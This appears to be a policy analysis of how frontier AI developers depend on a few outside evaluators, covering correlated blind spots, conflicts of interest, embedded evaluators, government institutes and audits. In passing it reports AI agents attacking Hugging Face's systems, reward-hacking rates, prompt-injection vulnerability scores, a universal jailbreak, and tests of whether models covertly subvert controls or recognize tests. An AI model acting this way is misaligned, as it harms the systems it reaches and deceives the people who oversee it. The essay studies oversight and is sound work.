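| 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The effect of serving rival developers on an evaluator's honesty depends on what the developers want. If they care more about credibility, honest reporting becomes the better choice for the evaluator once it has four clients. If they care more about avoiding bad news, honest reporting is always the worse choice, and each new client increases the disadvantage. This calculation leaves out donors, the public and the evaluators' own consciences, all of which favour honest reporting.

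METR's experience is somewhat reassuring. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. On 22 September it published a summary of its pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and in October Anthropic gave METR staff employee-level access. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR on 16 November. By then METR's November report had also contradicted Anthropic's account of its own pace.

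These events are weak evidence about other evaluators. OpenAI was under political pressure to bring in outsiders, and it had said on 9 October that it was finalizing contracts, so the November report on Anthropic may have come too late to affect them. METR does not depend on fees, whereas Irregular partly does. Apollo Research has investors who expect it to grow, and a long research relationship with OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), their joint work included stress-testing OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming, and Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls.

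No evaluator is publicly known to have lost work with other developers after a severe report on one. The idea that this happens is an inference from incentives, and Bak-Coleman's evaluator who fears losing future invitations is fictional. But a real case would be easy to miss, because developers do not have to explain why they stop inviting an evaluator. For example, Anthropic named Apollo as a tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not of Claude Opus 4.7, which could have many innocent explanations.

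## Whether new evaluators reduce the dependence

Accenture, Transluce and Goodfire all agreed in the autumn of 2026 to evaluate models from inside a developer. A new evaluator reduces the dependence on METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio only if it works in a risk area where the developer relies on a single outside evaluator and has enough access to find what that evaluator might miss. It also has to differ from that evaluator in its methods, funding and staff, or the two will tend to fail together.

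When the newcomer's chance of missing a problem, q, differs from the existing evaluator's, p, the formula for correlated misses becomes:

P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The figures in the table are invented. The existing evaluator always misses 30% of problems, and the table represents poor access as a higher chance of missing a problem.

| Newcomer | Chance that it misses (q) | Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both miss |
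|---|---|---|---|
| Works in another risk area | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Good access, nearly the same methods | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Poor access, unrelated methods | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fair access, fairly different methods | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

A new evaluator that meets every condition reasonably well cuts the risk almost in half, but one that meets one condition very well and another badly barely lowers it.

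Different methods matter less to a developer that only wants a backup in case its evaluator closes. A near copy of Apollo could take over Apollo's work, as long as the two did not rely on the same investors.

### Accenture and its Faculty business

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, six days after its chief executive called for embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. The alignment assessments would do the most to reduce the dependence, because the British institute was the only outside organization Anthropic named as having tested Claude Opus 4.7 for misalignment. Faculty has some experience. Meta listed it among the organizations that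 worked on biological weapons risks for Muse Spark, and Accenture calls it a recognized expert in testing models for some of the leading AI labs, but does not name them.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year combined, more than five times what METR raised in the six months before August. However, the stated expectation does not commit them to spending that much. Anthropic links the money to building evaluation capacity, while Accenture's press release refers more broadly to AI safety.

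Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training and speak directly to employees. That would be ample access, but Anthropic also says no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. If Anthropic's right to approve new firms' reports covers Faculty, it could stop Faculty from publishing an unwelcome finding.

Accenture's independence is the weakest point. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because it considers the work urgent, though the company says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. The two companies also have a much larger business relationship. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Constellation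 Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

Accenture clearly fails the condition in the evaluators' open letter that evaluators have no other significant business with developers. With about 9,000 clients and revenue of about $70 billion a year, it could survive the loss of Anthropic's evaluation fees far more easily than a start-up like Irregular could. But it may have more to lose from its business helping companies adopt Claude, because a harsh report on Claude could hurt those sales even if Anthropic never complained.

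Faculty differs from the existing groups in its people and probably in its methods. It has worked for governments and in defence and healthcare, and Anthropic expects the partnership to draw on Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. Their combined experience could uncover model failures in ordinary office work that groups focused on catastrophic risks don't look for.

The partnership could also create another shared evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Reuters reported in October that the parties were discussing a rule to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR has since signed with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban apparently applies to individuals.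 If it applied to organizations, giving each of the five American developers two evaluators would take ten organizations, and each would have to cover every risk area.

### Transluce and Goodfire

OpenAI named only Apollo as testing GPT-5.5 for deception, and most of its embedded programme deals with related questions. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. If OpenAI's evaluations leave out some kind of deception, Transluce may spot the omission and Apollo may find an actual case. But because Transluce starts from OpenAI's own tests, it could inherit some of the company's assumptions about what misbehaviour looks like.

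Transluce looks more financially independent of OpenAI than Accenture does, since it takes nothing from OpenAI beyond compute. Its people have closer ties to the existing evaluators, and its head of governance chairs their forum. It would probably be a good replacement for part of Apollo's work but a somewhat weaker check on Apollo's blind spots.

Goodfire's approach is the least like Apollo's. It will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training runs, whereas most evaluators study what a model does or writes. A model's internal computation might show that it has recognized a test even when its behaviour doesn't. If so, Goodfire could lower ρ for deception tests more than another group with its own scenarios could. But these methods are still new, and the public may get little independent evidence from them because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

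### Hugging Face and Gray Swan

Hugging Face, the platform whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked in July, has reportedly held early talks with Anthropic about evaluation. The talks do not give it access, and the risk areas it might cover are unclear. It knows open models well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that Hugging Face users have uploaded over three million models.

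Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and also develops models, more than 500 of which it has published on Hugging Face. In ITPro's *Nvidia's Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*, the Forrester analyst Charlie Dai said Hugging Face's value lies in its neutrality. He expected Nvidia to preserve that neutrality because wider use of open models sells more chips.

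Dai's argument works for a platform that hosts everyone's models but is less convincing for an evaluator. Nvidia would own an organization that inspects some of its largest customers, which also compete with it in building models. The open letter rules out evaluators owned by frontier AI companies, and whether Nvidia is one is debatable. Hugging Face would also be an awkward judge of OpenAI so soon after the attack.

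The start-up Gray Swan tests models without needing an invitation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, describes Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which scores models on 17 indicators. Gray Swan says it funds the public tests itself and controls the conclusions. One indicator is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figure for Grok is especially useful because xAI has not named any outside evaluator.

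Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it scores. OpenAI had named it as a jailbreak tester for GPT-5.5, and it has built 12 safety tests with Nvidia. The Nvidia tie does not seem to have made the scoring lenient. An Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, with a 94.3% probability of compromise across 15 attacks. The tracker's main limitation is that testing without an invitation is usually possible only once the public can use the model.

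The table shows what has changed in the five single-source risk areas of June 2026, for the developers that disclosed enough to identify them.

| Developer and risk area | Only named evaluator in June | Evaluators added or identified since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deception | Apollo Research | METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Anthropic, deception and misalignment | UK institute | Faculty; probably METR |
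| Anthropic, cyberattack | UK institute | Irregular; possibly Faculty |
| Meta, deception | Apollo Research | None known |
| Meta, cyberattack | Irregular | None known |

Anthropic and OpenAI each gained a new evaluator for deception, but METR, an existing evaluator, also took on work at both companies. Much of the improvement therefore comes from existing evaluators doing more. None of the new evaluators has announced embedded work at Meta, Google or xAI.

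### Government institutes as a second source

The British and American institutes are well suited to give a second opinion on cyberattack and biological weapons risks because taxpayers fund them and neither sells anything to developers. But their access depends on agreements that developers can abandon. The American institute's arrangement with OpenAI and Anthropic began in August 2024 with memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

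The release of GPT-5.5 showed how little a government tester can do when its access runs out. The British institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, in six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI released the model although the institute had been unable to verify the repair, and Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. The institute had the expertise and independence to find a serious flaw, but no power to delay the release until it could check the repair.

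A foreign government can also cut off the British institute's access to models. In September the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from the institute until American authorities had judged the models secure, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), which relays *The Telegraph*'s report, describes this as a request. By 12 October the administration had reversed itself. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic did not share the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute and gave no explanation.

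Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The two institutes are less independent of each other than they appear, because the US government can influence both institutes' access to models. They also agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, which makes sense for young organizations but probably makes their methods more alike. A developer that wanted protection against political interference would also need a private evaluator.

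### Developers testing each other

Rival developers have the staff, computing power and experience to test one another's models thoroughly, and no reason to protect a competitor's reputation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the external safeguards relaxed. Both published the results on 27 August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

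Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well as or better than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models respected the intended priority among conflicting instructions but did less well against jailbreaks. On scheming, they did especially well or especially badly depending on the subset of tests.

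These mixed findings suggest that neither company was using the exercise to attack the other. But the tests covered only models that were already public, so they could not have stopped an unsafe release, and both companies had released newer models by the time the results appeared. The exercise was still useful for comparing methods.

Competition also limited the access. About four weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through its API, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*, which relayed a Wired report. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI had been comparing Claude's coding and writing with its own models' and checking how Claude responded to prompts about subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI called such evaluation standard in the industry.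 Both positions were reasonable, since a rival that tests a model for safety also learns about its strengths.

In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (The Information) reported that the two companies had come close to a new arrangement. They dropped the plan after it reached the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan sees the collapse as evidence of a structural trap that voluntary safety agreements cannot escape, but one failed negotiation is weak evidence for such a general claim, particularly since the 2025 exercise did take place.

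Musk's proposal that month was much broader. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, citing CNBC, reports that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies to let competitors test their models before release. He compared this to having a rival mark your homework instead of marking it yourself. He admitted it might not be perfect but thought it far more likely to find problems.

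If eight companies tested one another's models, each model would have seven outside testers, which would nominally end the concentration. In practice the testers would probably see only a model's answers to their prompts, because no company would show a competitor its training records. Their reports would also be hard to trust, because a company might exaggerate a rival's faults before a launch, or go easy on a rival that would soon be testing its own model. Musk said at the time that his rivals had not accepted the idea.

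### An audit of a company and a test of a model

An evaluator tests a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. An auditor reads a company's policies, records and decisions to find out whether it did what it promised. Either can find a problem the other misses, because a company could follow its safety policy exactly and still release a dangerous model, while a careless company could release a harmless one.

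Transformer described an Illinois bill that builds on California's and New York's transparency laws by requiring audits of whether companies comply with their own safety policies. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, endorsed it. An audit requirement would legally oblige developers to let outsiders in, but it would not automatically add a second tester in any risk area. Anthropic's and Google's policies provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", so a company that commissioned none might pass its audit by recording why it thought none was appropriate.

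The audit requirement could at first send more work to the same few groups. An accounting or consulting firm can check whether a developer held the meetings its policy requires, but it may have to ask SecureBio or a similar group whether a claim about biological weapons is sound. Audits could still reduce dependence indirectly. Auditors would presumably learn which outside testers worked on each model, including those that no system card names. If the law let them publish the number of testers for each risk area, the public could see where a developer relies on one evaluator.

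A registry of auditors like California's would mainly help developers find and vet firms they have not worked with. Its effect would depend on the conditions for joining. If the state required secure offices, experienced staff and no other significant business with developers, the registry might list few organizations beyond those developers already use. If nearly any consulting firm could join, developers would have many to choose from, including some that had never tested a frontier model. Being listed would also be weak evidence that a firm can draw out a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack.

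### More evaluators or stronger ones

A long list of evaluators can be worse than a short one if the developer can choose whose report the public sees. Suppose a model has a serious problem and the developer hires n evaluators, each with an independent 30% chance of missing it. If the developer can read all the reports privately and publish only the mildest, the chance of having a clean one to publish is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. If it has to publish every report, the chance that all are clean is 0.3ⁿ.

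| Evaluators hired | Developer publishes the mildest report: chance it is clean | Developer publishes every report: chance all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.24% |

The evaluators are equally skilled in both columns, so the publication rule accounts for the whole difference. A developer is unlikely to commission five tests and hide four, because that would be expensive and would probably leak. It could get some of the same benefit more cheaply by hiring firms with a reputation for leniency, or by refusing to approve a new firm's report while approving a favourable one from an established group. There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer doing either, though outsiders would rarely be able to tell.

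Many of the people calling for more evaluators run AI companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic expects frontier developers to work with several evaluators at once, and OpenAI says it wants an ecosystem with "diverse expertise and approaches". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, which is also a reason to have alternatives. The case for more evaluators is sound, since one group's blind spots should not limit what the world knows about a model, but it would also give developers more choice over who tests their models.

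Others care more about the depth of evaluation. When Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and that Anthropic should add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped the arrangement would become standard, though Krell too said he would rather have the six than not.

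*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a strong central body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They want advanced models isolated from external networks at first, a rule that Irregular's open connection would have broken. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. His view is compatible with common containment rules, which are a normal response to such failures. The proposed body would oversee how organizations test without necessarily doing the testing, so the number of evaluators could grow without each developer deciding how careful its evaluators have to be.

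In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1, Leicht objects that many prominent evaluators share funders with organizations that lobby for more evaluations. He would prefer less mission-driven commercial firms, hired by government institutes or civil society groups that have no stake in the industry. He admits that the commercial route is also risky. AI safety leader Dan Hendrycks was involved in both Gray Swan and the drafting of a California AI bill, and Leicht thinks this overlap reduced political support for the bill, even though the overlap was eventually resolved.

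Leicht's proposal addresses shopping for lenient evaluators, because a firm that answers to a third party gains nothing by pleasing the developer. It would also make commercial newcomers more useful. Accenture's evaluation team, for example, would be easier to trust if a pooled fund chose and paid it, although Accenture's sales of Claude services would still be a conflict of interest. The developer would still have to give the chosen firm access, so the proposal needs either a law or an unusually strong commitment from the developer.

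None of these plans increases the number of people who can do the work. If 60 people are qualified, they could staff ten evaluators of six or two of thirty. Ten small teams would offer more variety, but if Krell is right, none of them could examine a whole developer. Accenture's billion dollars would help most if spent on training people who do not yet do this work, and least if spent on hiring staff away from METR and Apollo.
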